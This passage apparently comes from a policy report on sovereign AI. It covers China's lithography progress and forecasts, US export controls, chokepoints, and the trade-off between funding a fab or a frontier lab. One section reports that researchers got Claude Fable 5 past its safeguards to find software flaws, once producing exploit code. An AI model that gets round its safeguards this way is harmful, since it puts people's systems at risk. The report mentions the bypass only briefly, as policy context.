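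Ahn's suspicion fits Langdao Silex, which showed its source at a trade fair, better than the Shenzhen project, which the government tried to hide. Jeff Koch, a former ASML engineer who now works for the research firm SemiAnalysis, told Reuters that China could certainly build a suitable light source and that the only question was when. He would count a source as meaningful progress if it was powerful and reliable and did not cause too much contamination, but Langdao's is still far too weak.

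### How SMIC makes 7nm chips without EUV

SMIC makes its 7nm chips with immersion DUV machines by exposing the finest layers several times, a technique called multipatterning. In the simplest form, engineers split a layer's pattern between two masks, each carrying every second line. They print and etch the first set of lines, coat the wafer again, and print the second set in the gaps. The lines on each mask are twice as far apart as those in the finished pattern, so the machine can print them.

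Chipmakers can also multiply lines without aligning a second mask. They print one line, deposit a thin film on both of its sides and then remove the line, which leaves two narrower lines. Repeating the process turns the two into four. Chipmakers still have to use further masks to cut the lines to the right length, and each one needs accurate alignment.

Multipatterning can be profitable. TSMC began making 7nm chips with immersion DUV in 2018, before it used EUV. But multipatterning takes a lot of machine time. An immersion machine that exposes 200 wafers an hour and runs 70% of the time can handle about 10,000 wafers a month if each wafer needs 10 exposures, but only about 3,400 if each needs 30. A fab that uses multipatterning therefore has to buy more lithography machines, as well as more etching and deposition equipment.

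The technique also lowers the yield. If 20 additional rounds of printing and etching each spoiled 1% of the chips, the yield would fall to 82% before counting any other defects. Alignment is also a problem. If the lines on a layer should be 20 nanometres apart, but the machine places one set 2 nanometres too far left and the other 2 nanometres too far right, the gaps will alternate between 16 and 24 nanometres, and the narrow ones are more likely to cause faults. SMIC does not publish its yields, so outsiders cannot calculate how much it loses.

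The extra steps also keep each wafer in the fab longer, which slows the experiments that improve yields. All these problems get worse at smaller nodes. SMIC has been trying to make 5nm chips with immersion DUV but has apparently not reached a viable yield, according to the AI Futures Project. Domestic immersion machines would let China make more 7nm chips if foreign suppliers stopped selling to it, but would do little to help it reach more advanced nodes.

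### China's immersion machines

China has tried to make DUV machines since 2002, when it set up the lithography company SMEE as part of a national research programme. SMEE earned about $50 million from one early model but discontinued it for lack of interest. In 2011 it built a prototype of a 90nm machine, which has hardly sold since. A Chinese chip executive told the Financial Times in 2023 that "no chip manufacturer has ever dared to activate such a machine". Chipmakers had little reason to use one, since ASML's machines were faster and gave better yields.

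Yuliangsheng, a younger company with links to Huawei, has made quicker progress. It reportedly began in 2022, and by September 2025 it had a 28nm immersion machine in testing at SMIC.

*China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* (Potkin, Reuters, 28 July 2026), a report based on an unnamed source, identifies Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology as the company now in charge of production. Two state-owned shareholders founded it in August 2023 with registered capital of 7 billion yuan ($1 billion), and it has taken in teams from SMEE and Yuliangsheng. The production plans, which Reuters cites from The Information, are for about five machines in 2026 and roughly 20 in 2027. The first buyers would be SMIC, the chipmaker Hua Hong and the memory company CXMT.

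ASML expects to ship about 130 immersion machines in 2026 and raise capacity by 30% in 2027, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026). The increase alone would be 39 machines a year, nearly twice Aishengna's planned output. China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024, seven times as many as Aishengna would make in its first two years.

How well the machines work matters more than these numbers. On the earlier assumptions, five machines as good as ASML's could give 17,000 wafers a month the 30 exposures each wafer needs. If the Chinese machines were half as fast and ran half as much of the time, they could handle only about 4,000. That estimate also assumes they can align patterns accurately enough for 7nm chips, which nobody has shown publicly.

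Potkin's source said that the machines needed more testing and were far from matching ASML's. Two days later, DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported that Aishengna had already delivered the first five and that chipmakers were testing them. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, said in Liu's *China's DUV progress not the biggest threat to ASML, analysts say* (2026) that delivering a machine is very different from running it around the clock for a year. Five machines split among three companies are enough for testing but not for a large factory.

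The machines also rely on some critical parts from Japan, and late deliveries by suppliers have held back production this year, according to ChinaTechNews.com. In November SMEE announced that it sourced over 90% of the key components for its own wafer-printing machines in China and was moving them into volume production, according to DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026). The announcement does not establish that these are immersion machines, and the rest of the components could include the parts hardest to replace.

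Photoresist may be an even more serious gap. Chinese suppliers have less than 1% of the market for the kind that immersion machines use, according to *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (James, 2026). Fabs use it up constantly, so a Chinese fab with Chinese machines could still have to stop production if Japan cut off supplies.

### When China might succeed

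The AI Futures Project forecasts when two types of lithography machines will be in large-scale commercial use: immersion DUV machines that can make 7nm chips, and EUV machines that can make 5nm chips. It estimates the dates in two ways, both based on how long the same progress took elsewhere, mainly at ASML.

The first method uses the timeline of the whole industry, which took 23 years to get from the formation of EUV LLC to TSMC's use of EUV at 5nm. Adding 23 years gives 2038 if China's start date is 2015, when it made EUV a national goal, or 2044 if it is 2021, when its serious commercial efforts began. The second method compares products. ASML took 12 to 14 years to get from its demonstration machines to commercial 5nm production, so China, which had a prototype in 2025, should get there between 2037 and 2039.

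| Method | 7nm-capable immersion DUV | 5nm-capable EUV |
|---|---|---|
| Whole industry | 2032–2038 | 2038–2044 |
| Comparable products | 2033–2036 | 2037–2039 |

News headlines have simplified this forecast, which has a range of 2032 to 2038 for immersion DUV. ChinaTechNews.com reported "mid-2030s at the earliest", although the mid-2030s are the middle of that range. Tom's Hardware reported that a viable 7nm-capable machine would be complete by 2038, the latest date in the range.

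The July news is compatible with the forecast. Aishengna's first machines are for 28nm chips, and there are very few of them. The AI Futures Project had also accounted for Yuliangsheng's aim of mass production as early as 2027. It expected Yuliangsheng's machine to resemble ASML's NXT:1950i, which came out in 2009. ASML released a machine capable of 7nm six years later, and TSMC began selling 7nm chips nine years after the NXT:1950i came out. If Aishengna's 2026 machines are as good as the NXT:1950i, the same intervals give a range of 2032–2035, which is only a year earlier than the second method's range.

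A bigger weakness is that the forecast relies on a single company's history. ASML's dates partly reflect when its customers wanted each new generation of chips, so they do not show how fast ASML could have gone. In 2018 TSMC needed a new 7nm process as well as the machine, while SMIC already has the process and lacks only a domestic machine. China could therefore beat these dates by several years for immersion DUV. This argument is weaker for EUV, because SMIC has no EUV process ready and ASML's customers were already waiting for better machines.

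François-Xavier Bouvignies, an analyst at the bank UBS, wrote in September 2026 that China seemed to be at a similar stage to ASML in 2004. The Tom's Hardware headline, *China's EUV technology 'at a similar stage to ASML in 2004'*, applies this to EUV, but according to the article he was comparing lithography in general. The comparison works reasonably well for both immersion and EUV lithography. In 2004 ASML shipped its first immersion machine, and it had a working EUV prototype that was three years old. It was also about 15 years from commercial EUV production. If China took as long from 2026, it would get there in about 2041, which is within the AI Futures Project's range.

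UBS expects China to produce immersion DUV machines in high volume within two to five years but thinks it is unlikely to develop EUV machines within a decade, according to TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). UBS's date for immersion DUV looks much earlier than the AI Futures Project's because the two forecasts are for different milestones. China could make many immersion machines for 28nm chips by 2030 and still need years to improve them enough for 7nm. Forecasts for the same milestone disagree much less.

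| Milestone | Who expects it | Date |
|---|---|---|
| A first working chip from the EUV prototype | Chinese government, according to Reuters | 2028 |
| The same | People close to the project, according to Reuters | 2030 |
| Fully domestic DUV machines and pre-commercial EUV machines | Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, according to the AI Futures Project | By 2030 |
| High-volume production of immersion machines | UBS, according to TrendForce | 2028–2031 |
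| 7nm-capable immersion machines in large-scale use | AI Futures Project | 2032–2038 |
| Domestic EUV machines | UBS, according to TrendForce | Probably after 2036 |
| 5nm-capable EUV machines in large-scale use | AI Futures Project | 2037–2044 |

Patel's forecast conflicts with the others only if "pre-commercial" means nearly ready for sale. ASML had pre-commercial machines from 2006 until 2019.

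China has some advantages that ASML lacked. It knows which approach works, and its spies have repeatedly broken into ASML's computers. The third phase of its national chip fund has $48 billion to invest in areas including lithography. Demand for AI chips could create a market for more than 100 domestic EUV machines a year, while ASML's early customers bought only tens. AI may also help, since an EUV machine depends on millions of lines of code and better simulations could replace some experiments. But researchers will still have to wait months for a mirror and test the machines on real wafers.

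China's suppliers and chipmakers are weaker than ASML's partners were. Zeiss and Trumpf were world leaders before they worked on EUV, whereas many Chinese suppliers grew out of university laboratories. ASML could also test its machines with TSMC, Intel and Samsung, which knew enough to tell whether a fault came from the lithography machine or from elsewhere in the process. SMIC has less experience, and its low yields at the most advanced nodes leave it with fewer good wafers to learn from.

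China's advantages helped it most in building a prototype and will probably help less with reliable production, so the late 2030s seem a sensible estimate for commercial EUV. Immersion machines capable of 7nm could arrive in the early 2030s if Chinese chipmakers use domestic machines in large numbers. The AI Futures Project considers such use a much better sign of progress than any announcement of a new machine.

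A middle power starting from nothing would find it even harder to build lithography machines. Japan has a head start in immersion DUV because Nikon sells such machines, though Nikon had only 1.3% of the market in 2024. For EUV, the AI Futures Project's dates imply that China will need 16 to 23 years to produce commercial machines, counting from the start of its serious efforts in 2021. A country that began in 2027 and progressed at the same speed would have them between 2043 and 2050.

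## What happens when a foreign government cuts off supply

When a country relies on foreign models, chips or machines, another government can cut off its supply. The damage depends on how soon they stop working and how long it takes to replace them. A hosted model, which runs on its developer's computers and is used over the internet, can become unavailable within hours, as happened to Anthropic's customers in June 2026.

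### The withdrawal of Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which used the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a few trusted organisations for cyber defence. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws despite its safeguards, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

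On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees in the United States, from using either model, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The Commerce Department gave the company 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

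On 26 June the department let certain "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again, and the permission covered foreign employees of both the partners and Anthropic. Anthropic described these partners as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique over 99% of the time but also blocks harmless programming requests more often, according to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic also promised the US government earlier access to future models, quick reports of serious bypasses, and computing power for government tests. Foreign customers regained access to a slightly more restrictive model, on terms Anthropic had agreed with the US government.

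Anthropic disputed the reason for the order, though it had an obvious interest in doing so. In its tests, several less capable models, including Kimi K2.7 from China's Moonshot, found the same flaws. If that is right, the order denied foreign attackers little that they could not get elsewhere.

The practical damage was limited because customers had been using Fable 5 for only three days and Anthropic's older models kept working. Still, Woodward and Rogoyski report that some businesses had already built the withdrawn models into their work and had to stop mid-task. Losing every American model after years of use would do far more damage.

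The order also broke with the department's earlier advice. In three opinions published between 2009 and 2014, the department had said that using software over the internet, without receiving the code, was not an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that the order relied partly on a rule about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, yet applied to foreigners from every country. A customer with employees in Canada sued. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considered the government's legal authority plausible. Even a successful lawsuit would do little to help a hospital or bank that needed the model by the next day.

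### How allies reacted

G7 leaders met in France the following week. President Macron called the order a "strictly nationalist" reaction and urged the United States not to keep the best AI to itself, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2026). He also promised more money for French AI. The leaders discussed getting access to the most advanced models through trusted partners, according to Bloomberg Government's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026).

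The European Commission argued that such controls should not discriminate against trusted partners. The order came just as the EU was preparing to join Pax Silica, the American initiative on AI supply chains (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI takes centre stage at G7*). Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to pool computing power with countries such as Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain (Nolan, 2026, *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*).

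Many politicians described the order as a "kill switch" that Washington could use against Europe. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, disagrees, noting that users in the United States lost access to the models too. It thinks officials probably used export controls because they had no other legal tool immediately available. Leicht also considers the harm to allies accidental, but is not reassured. Goodwill between governments offers little protection against such accidents. An exemption for allies would work better if it were already in the rules, because officials would not have to remember it in an emergency.

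### How long each layer keeps working

Other kinds of supply take longer to fail. The table combines the effects of a cut-off with the lead times from earlier sections.

| What the country loses | When it hurts | What it can still use | Time to build its own replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hosted model | Within hours | Stored models and other suppliers | 18–40 months for a successful new developer |
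| Further deliveries of AI chips | Gradually, over several years | The chips it has installed | More than five years for a new chipmaker such as Rapidus |
| Parts, servicing and materials for a fab | Probably within months | Its stocks | At China's pace, 16–23 years for EUV machines |
| New open-weight models | Gradually | The copy it has stored | 18–40 months at the frontier, less for an older level of ability |

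Suppose a country has just enough chips for one frontier training run when deliveries stop. If the cost of a frontier run grows by a factor of 2.4 each year, the country's chips will cover 42% of a run after one year, 17% after two and 7% after three. The real decline would be steeper, because newer chips do more computing for the same money.

Better methods would partly make up for this. If they keep halving the computing needed for a given result every eight months, then after three years the same chips could train a model that would need 23 times as many chips today. The country's models could therefore keep improving while falling further behind the best.

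Chip age matters less for running a stored model, because each answer needs no more computing than before. The country would have difficulty serving more people as use grows, and some chips will also fail. If 5% failed each year and the country could not replace them, about four fifths would still work after four years.

A fab would probably run into trouble much sooner, because it needs a constant supply of fresh chemicals, and its machines need spare parts and specialist engineers. The MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress, would exploit this weakness by barring ASML from selling or servicing machines in China. The bill covers immersion DUV machines, including support for those already delivered, and gives allies 150 days to adopt matching controls, according to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China’s Access* (2026). It puts up to $9 billion of ASML's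 sales at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026).

Losing ASML's servicing would hurt SMIC sooner than losing access to new machines, because SMIC makes its 7nm chips on machines it already owns. SMIC could take parts from some machines to repair others, so its output would more likely shrink than stop at once. A U.S. bill that would affect ASML may be delayed until 2027, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026).

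### Foreign partners in national projects

Most national AI projects depend on foreign companies. In April 2026, 69% of the projects in the Sovereign AI Index disclosed a foreign partner. By the August update, the share had fallen to 63% because about half of the new projects disclosed none. Four fifths of the projects with foreign partners, or about half of all projects, involve an American company. CNAS also finds that Nvidia supplies 45% of the infrastructure projects.

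These figures understate countries' dependence on foreign suppliers. CNAS lists only South Korean partners for A.X K1, but SK Telecom trained the model on Nvidia's chips. CNAS reports that more countries are training models from scratch because they fear losing access to foreign ones. This does little to protect them if they train on imported chips.

The number of partners is also a poor guide to how soon a cut-off would hurt. Of the 25 model projects that disclose which existing model they started from, 14 used Meta's Llama. Those 14 projects can keep using their copies whatever the US government decides. Abu Dhabi's government cloud is more exposed, because the American company Oracle operates it and a US government order to Oracle could interrupt the service immediately.

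### What controls on chips and tools did to China

In October 2022 the United States imposed broad controls on sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a critical account in the Cairo Review, describes the controls as intended to slow China's progress while American companies pursued more powerful AI.

American policy has since changed several times. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped the computing power most countries could import and, for the first time, controlled the parameters of the most advanced closed models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. It later approved some sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China, but an official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived by July 2026 (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to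 China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). The same official then pressed his staff to approve sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

Chinese companies also found ways around the controls. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains that they could rent chips abroad that they were not allowed to buy. Others got restricted chips into China. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that they brought in more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). By Leicht's ratio of chips to electricity, that would be roughly 800,000 Blackwell chips, more than xAI has at Colossus 2.

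A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop Chinese companies from renting large numbers of AI chips. Suppliers now need a licence to send AI chips to any data centre in the world if they know it will provide a large amount of computing power to Chinese companies. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 H200 chips, half the number SK Telecom used at the peak of its training run. The rule also covers chips already delivered if their owner later uses them this way, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence.

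The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies there. The United States worries that chips will pass through these countries to China. As in June, countries that were not the target have lost some access.

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) concludes that better methods, weak enforcement and a growing grey market have undermined the idea that chips are a permanent chokepoint. Graylin and Rosenwasser likewise argue that export controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading. The Chinese developer Moonshot has come within about two months of the frontier, which supports this view. But Chinese developers had stockpiled, rented and smuggled chips, so their success does not show that a complete cut-off would have been harmless.

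The controls seem to have held back chipmaking much more. Four years after they began, China is still far behind in advanced processors and high-bandwidth memory. Some of this gap would exist anyway, because China was well behind before 2022.

The controls have probably also sped up the development of Chinese substitutes, mainly by giving them customers. Chinese chipmakers ignored domestic lithography machines while they could buy better ones from ASML, but they are now testing the domestic machines. Still, China began its EUV effort years before the 2022 controls. A new middle-power programme would have neither that head start nor China's huge home market.

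American officials have hesitated to cut off China's chip supply because that would push China to make its own. Leicht points out that they have less reason to hesitate with an allied middle power that cannot plausibly make its own chips.

### Chokepoints as leverage

Leicht expects Washington to consider blocking chip sales to his planned frontier developer once the project looks likely to succeed. He proposes a "coercion shield", in which the coalition would threaten to respond by withholding EUV machines and raw materials. If East Asian countries joined, it could also withhold memory chips.

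The threat would target Nvidia as well as the US government. Nvidia wants to sell to many customers and depends on factories that use ASML's machines, so it would have strong reasons to lobby for continued sales. The coalition would ask only to keep buying. Leicht thinks American officials, believing the US is far ahead, might tolerate a rival project rather than risk their own supplies.

The shield has several weaknesses. South Korea leads in memory, but Leicht doubts that it would reliably join, so the coalition might have to rely on ASML. Another weakness is that American export law applies to some goods made abroad with American technology, under the foreign direct product rule. The November rule kept that provision's worldwide reach for AI chips. For data centres that serve Chinese companies, it also removed the usual exemption for foreign products with a small share of American parts.

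Such rules can forbid a foreign company to sell but cannot force it to, so they would not stop the coalition from withholding machines. Washington could retaliate by stopping Cymer, in San Diego, from supplying ASML's light sources. But that would also stop ASML's deliveries to the factories that make Nvidia's chips, so Washington might prefer to retaliate in trade or defence.

Timing is a more serious problem. If ASML stopped delivering EUV machines, TSMC could keep making Nvidia's chips on the machines it already has. At TSMC's second Arizona fab, the gap between the first machine installations and volume production is about a year, so chip supplies might not suffer for about a year. The coalition, however, would lose its chip deliveries at once. Withholding parts and servicing would work faster, but it would damage the Taiwanese factories that make the chips the coalition wants.

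A chokepoint gives the most leverage when losing the supply does damage quickly and replacing it takes years. China's ban on Nexperia's exports threatened car production within weeks. Cutting off EUV machines does damage more slowly because factories can keep running for a while without new ones, even though the machines are extremely hard to replace.

Leicht himself warns that the shield would use up some of the coalition's best leverage, which could otherwise help governments negotiate access to American models or play the United States and China off against each other. Carrying out the threat would also encourage the United States to develop its own machines. Doubts about GPS similarly led Europe, Russia and China to spend tens of billions of dollars on alternatives, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. Replacing ASML would take much longer, so the coalition might be able to use the threat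 more than once.

Stopping ASML's sales to protect a joint AI project would still require the Netherlands to risk its most valuable company. The Dutch government has resisted the MATCH Act, and in December its trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, set off for Washington to lobby against it, according to ABC News' *Dutch minister heads to Washington in last-ditch bid to halt ban* (2026). That lobbying was meant to protect ASML's sales, so it doesn't show that the government would be willing to stop them for a joint project.

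Buying chips early would be safer protection. If the coalition took delivery of a million chips before Washington objected, it could keep training on them during a dispute. That would also give the threat to withhold machines more time to work.

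## Whether chip factories started now would arrive in time

A government that approved a fab in January 2027 would get competitive chips in January 2033 if the work took six years. TSMC's Arizona fabs take at least a year less, but Rapidus will probably need about six years for its AI chips. The fab would come too late if AI changed the balance of power between countries before then, but it could be useful for many years if AI spread more gradually.

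### If AI advances very fast

Sceptics of chip subsidies argue that most of the chips AI developers use in 2029 will come from fabs that are already running or under construction. If AI takes over most AI research in 2028, the developers with the most chips could run the most automated researchers and get far ahead of everyone else. A fab that opened in 2033 could then do little to help a country that had fallen behind.

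Supporters of export controls reply that chip policy can work much faster than this. A developer needs six to twelve months to buy and install chips, and perhaps another six to eighteen to train and finish a model on them. A government that blocks chip sales can therefore start to affect a rival's models within a year or two. Blocking sales of chipmaking machines takes longer to have an effect. China lost access to EUV machines in 2019, and the loss was clearly limiting SMIC by about 2023.

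The argument that chips matter most in the next two years supports export controls but does little to justify new fabs. If it is right, a middle power gains more from obtaining chips now than from starting a factory.

A stronger argument for building a fab is that nobody knows when AI will become decisive. A fab that opened in 2033 would be too late to help if AI became decisive in 2029, but would have three years to make a difference if that happened in 2036.

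### If progress is slower

If AI progress is slower, countries have time to put AI into factories, vehicles and power grids, and manufacturing capacity matters more. Rhodium Group explores this in two scenarios for 2035, which it presents as results of policy choices, not predictions.

In the "Winning" scenario, the United States and its allies stop trying to own everything separately and specialise instead. They open their public purchasing to one another's firms and create a joint market large enough to compete with China's. By then, running AI continuously takes more computing power than training it, so a large, reliable supply of chips gives the allies their advantage.

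In "Game Over", the United States relies on its lead in models and alienates its partners. China sells cheap robots, drones and vehicles around the world, and uses the data they generate to improve its AI. By 2035 it also has its own machines comparable to EUV machines. That is slightly earlier than UBS and the AI Futures Project forecast, although a technical breakthrough could come years before large-scale commercial use.

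Much of the manufacturing that matters in these scenarios does not need the most advanced chipmaking. A humanoid robot might contain about 1,000 chips made on older process nodes, and China already makes 40% of the world's older chips. Rhodium Group also cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that replacing all the Chinese components in Tesla's Optimus robot would raise its cost from $46,000 to $131,000. If AI spreads mainly through such robots, a country might gain more from making motors, sensors and 28nm chips than from a 2nm fab.

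Rare earths take even longer to secure than chips. Mines outside China take about eight years on average to develop, so a mine funded in January 2027 would open two years after the fab. Until then, China would keep its influence over the magnets used in robots and chipmaking machines.

Even with slower progress, a new fab might not find customers. In "Game Over", middle powers build their own fabs and data centres under protective rules, but each country's market is too small to use their full capacity. To pay for them, governments quietly accept Chinese money and components, and end up more dependent than before.

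Slower progress would also give chips time to spread through ordinary trade. The countries that used AI best would then gain the most, whoever made the hardware. A new fab could therefore be too late if AI advances quickly and unnecessary if it advances slowly. The case for building one depends on AI chips staying scarce, or governments continuing to restrict them, well into the 2030s. There was some evidence for this in 2026, when memory and packaging were in short supply and the United States extended its controls to data centres around the world.

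### How fast AI is advancing

OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028, nearly five years before the fab would open. In September 2026 it announced that it had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's researchers were using about three working days of agents' effort for every day of their own.

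The agents still fail often when they work alone. In October they completed, without help, 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Success also varied by type of work, from 79% for watching training runs for problems to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so the increases don't measure ability alone.

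The median researcher said they would give up 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff to keep the agents. The agents are evidently valuable, but few researchers would swap most of their colleagues for them. People at OpenAI also still decide what to research and which results to pursue.

Anthropic may be further along. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, spent 11 weeks there and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. METR tentatively attributed 80% of the speed-up to AI. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says Anthropic redacted most of the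 evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the estimate properly.

METR's findings affected forecasts immediately. Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. They mean AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

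The same AI Futures Project forecasters have changed their minds several times in a year. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that AI was progressing at about 65% of the pace in their earlier scenario, *AI 2027*. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved one forecast for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. As recently as August, the most bullish of them gave only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. They were right to respond to new evidence, but a government cannot redesign a six-year project every time a forecast moves by a year.

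Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the companies' internal data. Extending the benchmark trend suggests that in September 2026 the leading models could complete, 80% of the time, tasks that take a human 26.7 working hours. Naam puts this at 133 times the figure for real work inside OpenAI and 177 times the figure for Google, which would make the real figures about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

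Critics have replied that Anthropic may be ahead of both companies, and that some of the tasks researchers hand over may be impossible. Naam could not settle the first point because Anthropic has not published comparable data. An 80% success rate is also a demanding standard. Agents that succeed half the time can still speed up research considerably if people can quickly spot the failures.

METR's tests suggest how both sides could be partly right. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that abilities useful for AI research are growing fast but becoming harder to measure. But when models had to design new tests of AI, METR's staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). AI is improving fastest on tasks where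 a computer can check the answer, and it is unclear how far this progress will extend to choosing what to research.

Politics could also delay the decisive date. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist has called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. An effective slowdown would give a new fab more time to become useful. A government should therefore plan for a decisive date anywhere from 2028 to well beyond 2040.

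### Whether AI could speed up chipmaking

In June, the AI Futures Project forecast that China would have commercial EUV machines between 2037 and 2044, based mainly on how long ASML took. If its November forecast is right, superhuman AI researchers will have existed for about a decade by 2037. ASML's history would then be a poor guide, and both EUV machines and new fabs could arrive much sooner.

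AI should help most with chip design. Designers can simulate a circuit before anyone makes it, so AI agents can try many versions and check most of them automatically. Agents could especially help a newcomer such as Rapidus. If they did most of the work of converting customers' designs for its factories, those customers would have less reason to stay with TSMC.

Improving a factory's yield is harder because engineers have to wait for real wafers. In the earlier example, engineers needed about 22 months to cut defects to a fifth of their original level, because each three-month round of tests removed only a fifth of the remaining defects. If AI diagnosis let them remove two fifths per round, and each round still took three months, they would need just over three rounds, or nine and a half months, saving about a year.

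Building the fab and getting its machines to work would still take about three years. Robots might eventually shorten that too, but they would have to be built first. AI would also help TSMC, which has far more production data for it to learn from, so a newcomer could open its fab sooner and still be just as far behind.

### A worked example

Suppose a country is choosing in January 2027 between a frontier AI laboratory and an advanced chip factory. The laboratory would take two and a half years to reach the frontier, and the factory would take six years to make competitive chips. Suppose also that neither can change the country's position after a decisive date, which is equally likely to be January 2030 or January 2040.

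| | Laboratory | Fab |
|---|---|---|
| Ready | July 2029 | January 2033 |
| Years of use if the decisive date is January 2030 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Years of use if the decisive date is January 2040 | 10.5 | 7 |
| Expected years of use | 5.5 | 3.5 |

The laboratory's expected use is 5.5 years, the average of 0.5 and 10.5, and the fab's is 3.5 years, the average of 0 and 7. To justify choosing the fab, a year of its use must be worth at least 1.57 times as much as a year of the laboratory's (5.5 / 3.5).

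This calculation assumes that the laboratory stays at the frontier until 2040, which is very optimistic. If it stays there for at most three years, its use in the later case falls from 10.5 years to 3. Its expected use is then 1.75 years, half the fab's, so a year of the fab needs to be worth only half as much as a year of the laboratory.

In the later case, the laboratory would have to stay at the frontier for six and a half years to match the fab's expected use. None of the developers founded in 2023 is old enough to have done that, and xAI has already struggled to stay there.

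Even a strong belief in fast progress may not justify choosing the laboratory over the fab. With the three-year limit, the laboratory's expected use exceeds the fab's only if the early date has a probability of at least 89%, because being ready before January 2030 gains the laboratory only six months. If the early date were January 2028, neither investment would be ready. A government that expected AI to become decisive that soon should instead buy chips, store models and negotiate access.

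The fab's advantage is fragile too. It would disappear if the fab had only half the laboratory's chance of success, or if its chips stayed competitive for only three and a half years. A fab also needs new machines and processes to stay competitive, and GlobalFoundries stopped trying to keep up at 7nm.

The example's most serious omission is cost. Leicht's laboratory would cost about $500 billion over its first four years, or about $290 billion for each of its 1.75 expected years of use. A €30 billion fab would cost less than €9 billion for each of its 3.5 expected years of use. Neither figure is complete, because the laboratory would need more money after January 2031 and the fab would probably need subsidies after it opened. The laboratory could be much cheaper if it worked as efficiently as Moonshot, and it could rent out its chips if it failed. But on these figures, the laboratory would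 be better value only if a year of using it were worth more than 30 times as much as a year of using the fab.

The example also leaves out the value a fab could have after the decisive date. OpenAI expects that computing power may limit research more as AI removes other bottlenecks. If so, chips could become more valuable once AI does most of the research. A fab that opened after the decisive date could then still earn money and give its owner influence, because the leaders in AI would need its chips, though the country might have little say in how the best AI was used.

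Waiting might be sensible for the fab. If the state postponed its decision until January 2029, the fab would open in January 2035 and its expected use would fall from 3.5 years to 2.5. But by 2029 the state might be able to tell whether the early date was likely, and avoid spending €30 billion on a fab that would open too late. Waiting is less attractive for a laboratory because the cost of reaching the frontier is rising quickly.

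### How the choice differs between countries

**Countries with a strong chip industry** already benefit from it. ASML gives the Netherlands influence now, so in the worked example it would count for three years before January 2030 and thirteen before January 2040, an average of eight. Protecting such a lead is a good investment whether AI advances quickly or slowly, provided the company would otherwise risk losing it. Established chipmakers can also expand faster than newcomers. If one added a fab at home in three years, the fab's expected use would be five years, compared with 3.5 for a newcomer's.

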